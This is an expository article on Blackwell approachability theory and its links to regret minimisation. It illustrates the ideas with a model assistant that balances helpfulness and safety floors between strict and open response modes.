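# Guaranteeing Several Safety Constraints at Once with Approachability Theory

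## The setting: several requirements on an agent's long-run averages

Approachability theory is a branch of game theory about decision-makers who must keep several long-run averages within acceptable limits at once, in surroundings they do not control. The mathematician David Blackwell founded it with his 1956 paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*. Game theorists usually assume that a player cares about a single number, such as money won. According to *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010), Blackwell asked what a player can guarantee when every round produces a list of numbers and the opponent may be hostile.

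The theory now belongs mainly to online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions one at a time as data arrive. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, describe it as the natural way to formalise problems in which an algorithm must meet many demands at once. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, traces its influence as far as language model alignment, but warns that the link to current practice is much closer in some applications than in others.

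Developers of AI systems face demands of this kind. In its safety report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI company Anthropic measured unnecessary refusals of benign requests separately from bad responses to harmful ones. The model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

### The repeated game

The theory has two parties. The learner is the decision-maker whose long-run behaviour the guarantee covers. The adversary is whatever sets the conditions the learner faces, such as a rival, a crowd of users or the weather. It need not be malicious, but the theory lets it choose the worst conditions available because a guarantee that holds under those also holds under milder ones.

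In each round $t$, the learner picks a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over its actions, and draws an action $a_t$ from it. The adversary picks a condition $b_t$. The adversary may know the learner's method and everything from earlier rounds, but it must choose $b_t$ before seeing $a_t$. The action and the condition produce a payoff vector $r(a_t,b_t)$, which has one number for each requirement. The learner sees the result before the next round.

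What matters is the running average of these vectors,

$$\bar r_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,b_t),$$

and where it ends up. The target set $S$ is the region in which the average must lie for all requirements to hold. If every requirement is a floor, and every number measures the surplus over that floor, then $S$ contains exactly the vectors with no negative entry. A target set is approachable if the learner has a strategy that drives the distance between $\bar r_T$ and $S$ to zero as $T$ grows, against every adversary.

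In *Approachability in Unknown Games*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016) require that for any tolerance there be a round, the same for all adversaries, after which the average stays within that tolerance of the target with high probability. Otherwise a hostile environment could delay success for an arbitrarily long time. They also explain that using expected payoffs instead of the payoffs the learner actually draws makes little difference, because the gap between the two averages shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

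### An assistant with two modes

Suppose an assistant can answer in a "strict" or an "open" mode, and the traffic in each round is either benign or hostile. The developer sets a floor for helpfulness and another for safety. Each cell below gives the surplus over the helpfulness floor, then the surplus over the safety floor.

| | Benign traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | (−1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
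| Open | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, −3) |

Strict mode on benign traffic turns away people with harmless questions, so helpfulness falls 1 below its floor. Open mode on hostile traffic is worse because safety falls 3 below its floor. The assistant has to choose its mode before it learns which kind of traffic the round holds. If it knew in time, it could clear both floors in every round by using open mode for benign traffic and strict mode for hostile traffic.

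Suppose the assistant uses strict mode with a fixed probability $p$. If all the traffic is benign, the safety requirement is met, with an average of 0.5, and average helpfulness is $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$, so $p$ can be at most one half. If all the traffic is hostile, the helpfulness requirement is met and average safety is $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$, so $p$ must be at least three quarters. No $p$ satisfies both conditions, so no fixed mixture meets both requirements for every kind of traffic. This is still true if we exclude the all-benign and all-hostile cases. When a fifth of the traffic is hostile, strict mode can take up at most 56 per cent of rounds, but when four fifths is hostile, it has to take up at least 72 per cent.

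With an even mix of benign and hostile rounds, average helpfulness is $0.75-p$ and average safety is $2p-1.25$, so both are non-negative when $p$ is between 0.625 and 0.75. An assistant that knew it faced this mix could meet both floors with a small surplus by fixing $p$ at 0.7. But the right $p$ depends on the mix, which the assistant does not know when it has to act.

The floors apply to long-run averages, so single rounds can fall far below them. One open answer to hostile traffic loses 3 points of safety, and three strict answers to hostile traffic, or six answers of any kind to benign traffic, make up the full loss. Averaging in this way is reasonable for a rate of minor errors, but it is wrong for irreversible harm, where a developer would want a measure that counts breaches without letting good rounds cancel them.

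### Why one weighted score does not solve it

The assistant cannot use a single fixed mixture of actions, which is what scalarisation would give it. An engineer would probably try scalarisation first, maximising a weighted sum of the measurements. This reduces each round to a single number, which makes the theory of repeated play much simpler. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the classical result on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then guarantees the learner one fixed mixed action that does as well in the worst case as knowing the opponent's mixture beforehand.

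If helpfulness and safety each have a weight of one half, the best worst-case mixture uses strict mode two thirds of the time and secures a positive score of about 0.08 per round whatever the traffic. Yet helpfulness is a third of a point below its floor under purely benign traffic, and safety is a third of a point below its floor under purely hostile traffic. The score stays positive because the surplus on one measurement offsets the deficit on the other, even though each measurement is required to meet its own floor. Other weights lead to other mixtures, and every one of them fails against some traffic.

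Even when the assistant knows that the mix is half and half, maximizing a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety does not reliably produce an acceptable policy. If helpfulness has more than twice the weight of safety, the best policy is to stay open all the time, which leaves safety 1.25 below its floor. If it has less than twice the weight, the best policy is to be strict all the time, which leaves helpfulness 0.25 below its floor. At exactly twice the weight, every mixture has the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish acceptable mixtures from bad ones.

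Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same thing in a patrolling problem. An agent moving among three places must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral one. It can do this by tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between its two available moves. But no weighting of the rewards makes this policy the only optimal one. If the weights are all equal, every policy is optimal. Otherwise, the agent either returns to the neutral place whenever it can or stays in one monitored region permanently.

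The pattern is general. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that, for almost every choice of weights, all optimal solutions give the same trade-off. It also recalls an older limitation, that some efficient trade-offs may be unreachable with any weights. The assistant avoids the older limitation because randomising between modes can achieve any trade-off on the straight line between "always strict" and "always open". The uniqueness is still a problem, because all weightings but one select an end of that line, and the acceptable mixtures lie in between.

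Weights that adjust to past shortfalls can meet requirements that no constant weights can. In the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the weight on a requirement rises while the agent is behind on it and falls while the agent is ahead. The patrolling agent then keeps switching between policies, each of which would fail on its own, and its time in each monitored region still averages out at the required third. In a larger simulation with four regions, all 100 runs met every requirement. That environment followed fixed rules, with no adversary choosing its behaviour, so the result does not settle what would happen against one.

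### Regret, and two kinds of adversary

Researchers in online learning most often judge a learner by its regret: how much better the best single fixed action would have done against the same sequence of conditions. If $u(a,b)$ is a score for one round,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

A no-regret algorithm has total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so its regret per round approaches zero. Abernethy and colleagues use a standard version in which total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

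Regret measures an agent's score relative to its alternatives, so an agent can have no regret and still miss an absolute floor. Suppose an assistant stays in strict mode permanently, half its traffic is hostile, and its score weights the requirements equally. It has no regret, because open mode would have scored lower over the same rounds, but it misses the helpfulness floor by 0.25 per round forever. Low regret on a weighted score is therefore no evidence that the separate requirements hold.

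The conditions an agent faces may also depend on its own earlier actions, which complicates the problem. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, whose choices do not depend on the learner's past actions, from an adaptive one, whose choices may depend on all of them. A log of last month's requests, replayed to an assistant, is an oblivious adversary. Users become an adaptive adversary when they notice which tricks worked yesterday and try them again today.

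Against an oblivious adversary, regret measures how much less the learner would have lost by playing other actions. An adaptive adversary would have reacted to those other actions, but regret is calculated as if it still reacted to the actions the learner really took. In an example from Arora and colleagues, one opening action causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does next, and any other opening causes no later loss. A player who chooses the bad opening has almost the largest possible total loss but zero regret, because all actions have the same loss from the second round on.

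Their remedy is policy regret, which compares the player's loss with the loss another sequence of actions would have led to, including the adversary's reactions. It is a more accurate measure, but much harder to keep low. As *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) restates the result, there is an adaptive adversary against which any online learning algorithm has policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen because, as in the bad opening, the player cannot know about the trap before it closes. Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result for adversaries that remember only a limited number of past rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds, long enough for the adversary to forget earlier actions, and learns from the average over the block. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ then has policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$.

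Requirements on averages avoid part of this trouble. Whether the assistant's average safety has stayed above its floor depends only on the rounds that took place, so the question has a clear answer even if the traffic was reacting to the assistant all along. However, the target set does not reward a learner for making the adversary less hostile. A learner that provokes hostile traffic and copes with it satisfies the floors just as well as one that never provoked any.

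### What the learner gains from watching

However long it runs, the assistant cannot guarantee both floors without some sign of what traffic it has been serving. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper drawn from a 1959 doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, considered a learner who finds out nothing about the adversary's past choices. Such a learner can approach a target set only if some single mixed action keeps the expected payoff inside the set against every condition, even if the learner remembers its own past actions. The assistant has no such mixed action. Katz also showed that the class of approachable sets becomes much larger once the learner can see the adversary's past choices.

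Rigollet and Forrow (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, give a simple example of how observing the adversary's past moves helps the learner. The learner and the adversary each name a number between 0 and 1. The payoff vector is the pair of numbers, and the target set consists of the pairs in which the two are equal. The learner cannot guarantee a match in a single round, but over many rounds it only has to repeat the adversary's previous number. The two running totals then never differ by more than 1, so the difference between the two averages approaches zero.

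Copying the previous round fails for the assistant when hostile and benign rounds alternate. If it uses strict mode after a hostile round and open mode after a benign one, it is strict in every benign round and open in every hostile one, and it averages −0.25 on helpfulness and −1.25 on safety. Choosing strict mode with probability 0.7 in each round would have met both floors on this even mix of traffic. Copying works in the number game because that game only requires matching the adversary's average. The assistant needs a rule that responds to its own running surplus and deficit, and Blackwell's theorem determines whether such a rule exists for a given set of floors.

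## Blackwell's theorem: when a learner can force its averages into a target set

Blackwell proved that, when the target consists of floors on averages, a learner can force its averages into the target if it would have an acceptable reply to each mix of conditions when told the mix beforehand. This test is lenient because the reply can depend on the mix, even though the learner isn't told the mix in the actual game. The assistant with two modes therefore needs a suitable mixture for each kind of traffic and a way to find the right one as it goes, rather than one mixture that works for all traffic.

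### Two conditions that amount to the same thing

The theorem covers target sets that are closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. A floor on one average, or on a weighted sum of averages, allows a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region that satisfies several floors at once is the overlap of their halfspaces, which is always convex.

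Let $x$ be a mixed action of the learner, $y$ a probability distribution over the adversary's conditions, and $r(x,y)$ the expected payoff vector when the two meet. The response condition holds if every mix of conditions has an acceptable reply:

$$\text{for every } y \text{ there is an } x \text{ with } r(x,y)\in S.$$

The halfspace condition holds if the learner can defend every flat boundary around the target with one mixed action:

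$$\text{for every halfspace } H\supseteq S \text{ there is an } x \text{ with } r(x,y)\in H \text{ for every } y.$$

Blackwell's theorem is that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when the response condition holds, or equivalently when the halfspace condition holds. According to Abernethy and colleagues, Blackwell's main theorem used halfspaces, and the response version is essentially a corollary.

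Under the response condition, the learner may see the adversary's mix before choosing, but its payoff must be in the target set. Under the halfspace condition, it must choose first, but its payoff only has to be in one halfspace containing that set.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem connects the two. Any halfspace that contains the target consists of the vectors $z$ with $w\cdot z\ge c$, for some weights $w$ and threshold $c$. The weighted score $w\cdot r(x,y)$ is a single number, so we can treat the problem as an ordinary game between the learner and an opponent who wants the score to be low. If the response condition holds, a learner who knows the opponent's mix can always score at least $c$. By the minimax theorem, the learner can guarantee this without knowing the mix, so it has one mixed action that scores at least $c$ against everything. That mixed action may differ from one halfspace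 to another, so the argument does not give a single action that satisfies all the requirements together.

For the converse, suppose the response condition fails because the learner has no acceptable reply to some mix $y_0$. The expected payoffs that the learner can obtain against $y_0$ form a convex set that does not touch the target, so a flat boundary can separate the two. When the adversary uses $y_0$, no action by the learner keeps the expected payoff in the halfspace on the target's side of that boundary, so the halfspace condition also fails. Abernethy and colleagues make this argument with a more general minimax theorem that Maurice Sion proved in 1958, which allows the players to choose from continuous ranges of actions.

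Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, builds up to the theorem from single numbers to halfspaces to convex sets, and shows that a halfspace is approachable exactly when one mixed action forces it. A learner with a single floor therefore needs no memory. Memory becomes useful when the learner has at least two requirements and needs different mixed actions to meet them.

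### Checking the two floors

For the assistant, the response condition is easy to verify. Let $q$ be the share of hostile traffic and $p$ the probability of strict mode. When both kinds of traffic occur, the two floors hold on average if

$$\frac34-\frac{1-q}{8q}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{q}{4(1-q)}.$$

The lower limit comes from safety and the upper limit from helpfulness. Some values, cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary, are:

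| Share of hostile traffic | Strict probabilities that meet both floors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.25 to 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.72 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.75 to 1 |

If $\rho=q/(1-q)$ is the ratio of hostile to benign traffic, the upper limit of the range exceeds the lower one by $\tfrac14\left(\rho+\tfrac{1}{2\rho}-1\right)$. Since $\rho+\tfrac{1}{2\rho}$ is at least $\sqrt2$, the range is always at least 0.10 wide. It is narrowest when about 41 per cent of the traffic is hostile. Every mix of traffic therefore has an acceptable reply, so the pair of floors is approachable.

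### The projection algorithm

Blackwell's proof includes a method for the learner to follow. Farina (2023), in *Blackwell Approachability*, sets it out as a short routine for each round. In the notation used here, after $t$ rounds the learner does the following:

1. It computes its average payoff vector so far, $\bar r_t$.
2. It finds the point $\pi_t$ of the target set that is nearest to $\bar r_t$. This point is the projection of the average onto the set.
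3. If the average is already in the set, it may choose any action. Otherwise it takes the difference $w_t=\pi_t-\bar r_t$ as its weights.
4. It chooses a mixed action $x$ that is safe for those weights, meaning that $w_t\cdot r(x,b)\ge w_t\cdot\pi_t$ for every condition $b$, and draws its next action from $x$.
5. It observes the new payoff vector and adds it to the record.

The halfspace condition guarantees that step 4 has a solution, because the weights and the nearest point define a halfspace that contains the whole target and just touches it. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, notes that finding the mixed action is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

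When the target consists of floors, the learner finds the projection by replacing each negative average with zero and leaving the others unchanged. The weight on each requirement is then its current shortfall, so a requirement with a surplus has zero weight. The learner still maximises a weighted sum, as in scalarisation, but it recalculates the weights every round from its averages so far.

Suppose the assistant has handled ten requests. Six were benign, and it answered five of them in strict mode and one in open mode. Four were hostile, and it answered two in each mode. Its totals are −2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, so its average is (−0.2, −0.1). The nearest point in the target set is (0, 0), so the weights are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a ratio of 2 to 1.

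With these weights, the score for a benign request is $2(1-2p)+0.5$, which is non-negative if $p$ is at most 0.625. The score for a hostile request is $2(0.5)+(4p-3)$, which is non-negative if $p$ is at least 0.5. Being strict with any probability from 0.5 to 0.625 is therefore safe.

If the assistant picks the middle of this range, 0.5625, the expected payoff is (−0.125, 0.5) for a benign request and (0.5, −0.75) for a hostile one. With these payoffs in the eleventh round, a benign request improves both averages. A hostile request lowers average safety from −0.1 to −0.16 but raises average helpfulness from −0.2 to −0.14. In both cases the distance from the target shrinks, from 0.224 after ten rounds to 0.198 if the request is benign and 0.210 if it is hostile.

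The assistant has to adjust $p$ as its record changes. After a benign request, most of the remaining shortfall is in helpfulness, and the safe range for $p$ moves down to between 0.22 and 0.56. After a hostile request, safety is further behind than helpfulness, and the range moves up to between 0.64 and 0.79. If only safety is short, $p$ must be at least 0.75, and if only helpfulness is short, it must be at most 0.5.

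Perchet points out that the algorithm uses the payoff vectors and not the adversary's actions. So the assistant can run it without finding out which requests were hostile, as long as someone measures its two scores after each round.

### Why the distance shrinks

Let $d_t$ be the distance from the average to the target after $t$ rounds. To bound the next distance, the proof measures how far the new average lies from the old nearest point $\pi_t$. The new nearest point can only be closer. Since the new average is a blend of the old average and one new payoff vector,

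$$\bar r_{t+1}-\pi_t=\frac{t}{t+1}\,(\bar r_t-\pi_t)+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(r_{t+1}-\pi_t).$$

Squaring both sides and using $w_t=\pi_t-\bar r_t$ gives

$$(t+1)^2d_{t+1}^2\;\le\;t^2d_t^2+\lVert r_{t+1}-\pi_t\rVert^2-2t\,w_t\cdot(r_{t+1}-\pi_t).$$

Step 4 takes care of the last term. The learner chose its mixed action so that the expected value of $w_t\cdot r_{t+1}$ is at least $w_t\cdot\pi_t$, whatever the adversary does. The last term therefore cannot increase the distance in expectation. If $\Omega$ is the largest possible distance between a single payoff vector and a nearest point, then

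$$(t+1)^2\,\mathbb E[d_{t+1}^2]\;\le\;t^2\,\mathbb E[d_t^2]+\Omega^2.$$

Adding up these inequalities over the first $T$ rounds gives $T^2\,\mathbb E[d_T^2]\le T\Omega^2$, and so

$$\mathbb E[d_T]\le\frac{\Omega}{\sqrt T}.$$

The learner's total shortfall can be thought of as $T d_T$. If each new payoff pushed straight away from the target, this total would grow in proportion to $T$, and the average would never improve. The safe action rules out a push in that direction. At worst, the expected payoff moves at a right angle to the existing shortfall, so the squares of the lengths add, by Pythagoras's theorem. The total then grows like $\sqrt T$, and dividing by $T$ shows that the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

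*Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) describes this rate as optimal. A coin-matching game shows why a learner cannot beat it in general. The learner and the adversary each show one side of a coin. The payoff is 1 if the sides match and −1 if they differ, and the target is an average payoff of exactly zero. If the adversary tosses a fair coin every time, the payoffs are fair coin flips whatever the learner does, and the average of $T$ such flips typically lies about $1/\sqrt T$ from zero.

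For the assistant, $\Omega$ is about 4. This is the largest possible distance, between the payoff of an open answer to a hostile request, (0.5, −3), and the point (0, 1), which would be the nearest point in the target set if average safety were at its maximum and average helpfulness were below its floor. The bound is then about $4/\sqrt T$. The assistant needs about 1,600 rounds to bring the expected distance down to 0.1, at which neither floor is missed by more than 0.1. A distance of 0.01 takes about 160,000 rounds, because each tenfold gain in accuracy requires a hundred times as many rounds.

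Lee and colleagues state a general bound of $2L/\sqrt T$ on the distance to the target set after $T$ rounds, where $L$ is the length of the longest payoff vector. Under this bound, getting within 0.1 would take 3,700 rounds. Both numbers are upper limits for the worst traffic, and an assistant with ordinary traffic may reach that distance much sooner.

These bounds concern expected distance, so an unlucky draw can still set the assistant back. If it draws open mode for a hostile request in the eleventh round above, its distance jumps from 0.224 to 0.39. A single draw matters less as the number of rounds grows. For convex targets, Perchet proves that the probability that the average's distance will ever again exceed a $1/\sqrt T$ bound by more than a fixed margin falls exponentially with the number of rounds already played. For targets of arbitrary shape, the guaranteed limit on this probability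 falls only in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

The learner can also make some mistakes in step 4. Lee and colleagues show that if its action fails to be safe in $m$ rounds, the bound grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+2m}$. Four failures at most triple the bound, which still shrinks to zero. But if the action were unsafe in 1 per cent of all rounds, the assistant's bound would level off at about 0.86, which is too weak to be useful. Perchet shows that the average still converges in expectation if the action in each round is only nearly safe, provided that the errors shrink to zero over time.

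Projection is not the only way to choose a boundary that works. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds one by solving an auxiliary minimax game. Its advantage is that the learner only needs a procedure for replying to a known condition, which is closer to the response condition than to the halfspace condition. The boundary is in a sense a weaker choice than Blackwell's, but the next payoff still falls on the right side of it, and the convergence proof uses the same Pythagorean argument.

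### When the adversary can keep the average out

A target set is excludable if the adversary can keep the learner's average at least some fixed distance away from it in the long run, whatever the learner does. Blackwell proved that every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable. If the response condition fails, some mix of conditions has no acceptable reply, and the adversary can exclude the target by drawing its conditions from that mix in every round. By the law of large numbers, the learner's average ends up among the payoffs available against that mix, none of which is in the target.

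Suppose the developer raises both of the assistant's floors by 0.2, and each request is hostile with probability 0.4. If the assistant uses strict mode with probability $p$, its average helpfulness is $0.8-1.2p$ and its average safety is $1.6p-0.9$, both measured from the old floors. Helpfulness reaches 0.2 only if $p$ is at most 0.5, and safety reaches 0.2 only if $p$ is at least 0.69, so the assistant can't meet both new floors. It gets closest at $p=0.62$, where it misses the helpfulness floor by 0.144 and the safety floor by 0.108. Its distance from the target is then 0.18, and no learning method can reduce it.

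This adversary does not react to anything, so it could be an ordinary crowd of users, two fifths of them hostile, arriving in random order. The randomness matters because if hostile requests followed a regular pattern, the assistant could anticipate them and switch modes in time.

The algorithm remains useful when the target is out of reach. Let

$$\delta=\max_y\,\min_x\; d\big(r(x,y),S\big),$$

which is the distance that remains when the adversary uses its best mix and the learner replies as well as possible. Perchet proves that if the learner keeps following the projection algorithm, taking the best available mixed action when no safe one exists, its average comes within $\delta$ of the target in the limit. No learner can guarantee less. For the raised floors, a mix with 40 per cent hostile traffic is as bad as any to two decimal places, so the assistant ends up at most 0.18 from the target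 against every adversary. It does not need to know $\delta$ to achieve this.

This matters because working out $\delta$ beforehand can be very hard. Mannor and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that deciding whether even a single point is approachable is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The two-mode assistant is easy to check because the answer depends on one probability. A developer with many actions and requirements may have to run the algorithm without knowing whether the target is approachable. Good results against last month's traffic would not settle the question, since worse traffic might still keep the average outside the target.

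Where the calculation is feasible, it also shows how far the floors can rise before the target stops being approachable. For the assistant, both floors can rise by about 0.07. A developer who wants the assistant to clear the original floors, not just come close to them, can have it aim 0.07 higher. By the same bound, about 3,300 rounds are then enough for its expected averages to clear the original floors against any traffic.

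In Blackwell's original setting, where the learner observes its payoffs and every round offers the same choices, a convex set is either approachable or excludable. This rule can fail when the learner receives only partial signals, the subject of *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011). Approachability is also more complicated when an action can permanently end the game. For such games, *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (2016) gives one condition that is sufficient for a weaker form of approachability and a different condition that is necessary.

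### Targets that are not convex

The target set is convex when an agent must meet every requirement and each one sets a minimum for an average, but it is often not convex when meeting any one requirement is enough. For example, a developer might accept an agent that makes very few errors, or one that makes more errors but refers most of its cases to a person. The midpoint between two acceptable records may then be unacceptable.

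The projection algorithm can still work when the target set is not convex. A point outside the target may then have several nearest points in it, and the learner needs a safe mixed action for only one of them. A closed set with this property at every outside point is called a B-set, after Blackwell, who proved that every B-set is approachable. The squared-distance argument still applies unchanged because it doesn't use convexity. *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) credits Hou (1971) and Spinat (2002) with the converse, that every approachable set contains a B-set. Together these results characterise the approachable closed sets completely, but the test is harder to apply than in the convex case because the learner needs a safe action for each possible direction of shortfall from a set that may have an awkward shape.

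The response condition is no longer enough. Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues (1995), in *A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games*, retell an example of Blackwell's. The learner can rest, with payoff (0, 0), or work, in which case the adversary chooses between payoffs (1, 0) and (1, 1). The target has two separate pieces. In one, the first average is one half and the second is at most one quarter. In the other, the first average is 1 and the second is at least one quarter.

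If the learner knows the adversary's mix, it can always bring its average into the target set. Let $q$ be the probability that the adversary chooses (1, 1). If $q$ is at least one quarter, the learner can work all the time and average $(1,q)$. If $q$ is at most one half, it can work half the time and average $(\tfrac12,\tfrac q2)$. These cases cover every $q$, so the response condition holds.

But the adversary can prevent the average from settling there. It chooses (1, 0) whenever the first average is at least three quarters, and (1, 1) whenever it is lower. If the learner tries to stay near the "always work" piece, its second average falls towards 0, and if it tries to stay near the "work half the time" piece, its second average rises towards one half. In either case the average leaves the target, and to get from one piece to the other it has to cross a gap where it is far from both. The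 halfspace condition does not rule out this failure, because any halfspace that contains both pieces also contains the gap between them.

The target is not excludable either. Suppose the learner works for the first $n$ rounds. If its second average is then at least one half, it works for another $n$ rounds, after which the second average is still at least one quarter. If the second average is below one half, the learner rests for $n$ rounds, which halves both averages. In both cases, the averages are exactly in the target set at round $2n$, however large $n$ is, though the learner cannot keep them there. Anand and colleagues report that with only one measurement, every closed set, convex or not, is either approachable or excludable, so a closed set that is neither requires at least two measurements.

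The learner succeeds at round $2n$ because it can plan for a known date. A set is weakly approachable if, for every sufficiently distant date, the learner has a strategy, which may depend on the date, that brings its average close to the set on that date. Blackwell conjectured that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable, and Vieille proved it in *Weak Approachability*, using results about games played in continuous time for a fixed duration. Letting the strategy depend on the date makes more sets reachable, but Perchet shows that letting it depend on the permitted error does not. For a developer, weak approachability means an agent's averages can be made acceptable on the day of a scheduled audit, while approachability means they can be made to stay acceptable from some point on.

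## Approachability as regret minimisation, and the cost of adding requirements

In each round, the projection algorithm picks weights for the requirements and then a mixed action that is safe for those weights. Only the choice of weights uses the nearest point of the target set. Abernethy and colleagues proved that any no-regret algorithm can choose the weights instead, and conversely that any method for approaching target sets yields a no-regret algorithm. Many researchers had considered approachability strictly more powerful than regret minimisation.

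### From low regret to approachability

The proof starts with target sets that are cones. A convex cone contains every sum of its members and every non-negative multiple of them. The region in which all averages clear their floors is a cone, because adding or scaling surpluses never creates a shortfall. The polar cone $C^\circ$ of a cone $C$ consists of the vectors $\theta$ with $\theta\cdot z\le 0$ for every $z$ in $C$. The distance from any point to the cone is then

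$$d(z,C)=\max_{\theta\in C^\circ,\ \lVert\theta\rVert\le 1}\theta\cdot z.$$

For floors, the polar cone contains the vectors $\theta$ with no positive entry. If we write $w=-\theta$, the distance is the largest weighted shortfall $-w\cdot z$ over non-negative weight vectors $w$ of length at most 1. After its first ten requests, the assistant with two modes had an average of (−0.2, −0.1). Putting all the weight on helpfulness gives a weighted shortfall of 0.2, and equal weights give 0.212. The projection algorithm's weights, in the ratio 2 to 1, give the maximum of 0.224, which is the distance found earlier.

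Measuring the distance therefore means finding the worst weights, which a no-regret algorithm can do as the rounds go by. Each round has three steps:

1. The no-regret algorithm picks non-negative weights $w_t$ of length at most 1.
2. The learner uses a mixed action that is safe for them, so that the expected value of $w_t\cdot r_t$ is at least zero under every condition.
3. The learner observes the payoff vector $r_t$, and the no-regret algorithm receives the weighted shortfall $-w_t\cdot r_t$ as its score.

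With expected payoffs, the guarantee takes one line:

$$T\,d(\bar r_T,C)=\max_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(-w\cdot r_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(-w_t\cdot r_t)+\text{Regret}_T\;\le\;\text{Regret}_T.$$

The equality follows from the polar-cone formula, and the first inequality follows from the definition of regret. The second inequality holds because the safe actions keep the no-regret algorithm's total score at or below zero. So the distance to the target is at most the regret per round.

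Abernethy and colleagues use online gradient descent, a no-regret algorithm that Martin Zinkevich published in 2003. When the requirements are floors, the algorithm raises a requirement's weight after a shortfall and lowers it after a surplus, much as the weights were adjusted in the patrolling problem. It keeps every weight at zero or above, and scales the whole list of weights down to length 1 if it is longer than that. Its regret is at most $DG\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two permitted lists of weights and $G$ is the length of the longest payoff vector. For the assistant, $D=\sqrt2$ and $G$ is about 3.04, so the average payoff is within $4.3/\sqrt T$ of the target set. This bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 after about 1,850 rounds, compared with 1,600 under the earlier bound for the projection algorithm.

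A target set that is not a cone needs an extra step. Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate that always equals 1, which turns the set into a slice of a cone in a larger space. The bound then grows by a factor of one plus the length of the longest vector in the set. If that length is 3, the factor is 4, and the same accuracy takes 16 times as many rounds. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, removes this factor with a distance formula that holds for any closed convex set:

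$$d(z,S)=\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le1}\Big(\theta\cdot z-\max_{s\in S}\theta\cdot s\Big).$$

Shimkin also shows that Blackwell's own algorithm chooses the weights that would have produced the largest total shortfall over all past rounds, a rule that online learning researchers call "follow the leader". This rule can have high regret in general. But adding a suitable penalty on long weight vectors would change only their length here, and the safe action depends only on their direction, so the algorithm still achieves the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate. If the target has a smooth boundary, the average of the expected payoffs approaches it faster, at $\log T/T$. A region bounded by two or more floors has corners, so this result doesn't cover it.

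### From approachability to low regret

For the converse, let the payoff vector have one entry for each action, equal to what that action would have scored in the round minus what the learner scored. The running total of each entry is the learner's regret towards that action. The target is the non-positive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive entry, and a learner whose average payoff vector approaches it has no regret. The response condition holds because a learner who knows the mix of conditions can play the best action against it, so no alternative scores higher. The target is therefore approachable by Blackwell's theorem.

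In this game, the projection algorithm finds the nearest point of the target by replacing each positive regret with zero, so the weights are the positive regrets. A safe mixed action chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. This is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000.

Suppose the assistant's score weights helpfulness and safety equally. Strict mode scores −0.25 on a benign request and 0.75 on a hostile one, while open mode scores 0.75 and −1.25. Over its first ten requests, six benign and four hostile, the assistant scored −1.5. It would have scored 1.5 by always using strict mode and −0.5 by always using open mode. Its regret is therefore 3 for strict mode and 1 for open mode, so regret matching uses strict mode on the next request with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

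If the eleventh request is benign, the expected regret towards strict mode falls by 0.25 and the expected regret towards open mode rises by 0.75. If the request is hostile, the regret towards strict mode rises by 0.5 and the regret towards open mode falls by 1.5, again in expectation. With weights of 3 and 1, these changes cancel in both cases, so the vector of expected changes is at a right angle to the vector of existing regrets, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem.

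After the same ten requests, the projection algorithm for the two floors needed a strict probability between 0.5 and 0.625. Regret matching picks 0.75 because its payoff vector contains regrets on a combined score instead of the floors.

Abernethy and colleagues prove the converse for a wider class of problems, in which the learner picks a point $x$ from any bounded convex set $K$, then learns the loss vector $f$ and incurs the loss $f\cdot x$. Their payoff vector consists of $f\cdot x$ and the entries of $-f$. The regret towards any fixed point in $K$ is a weighted sum of these entries, and the target contains the vectors for which no such sum is positive. The regret per round is at most the distance from the average payoff vector to the target, multiplied by one plus the length of the longest vector in $K$.

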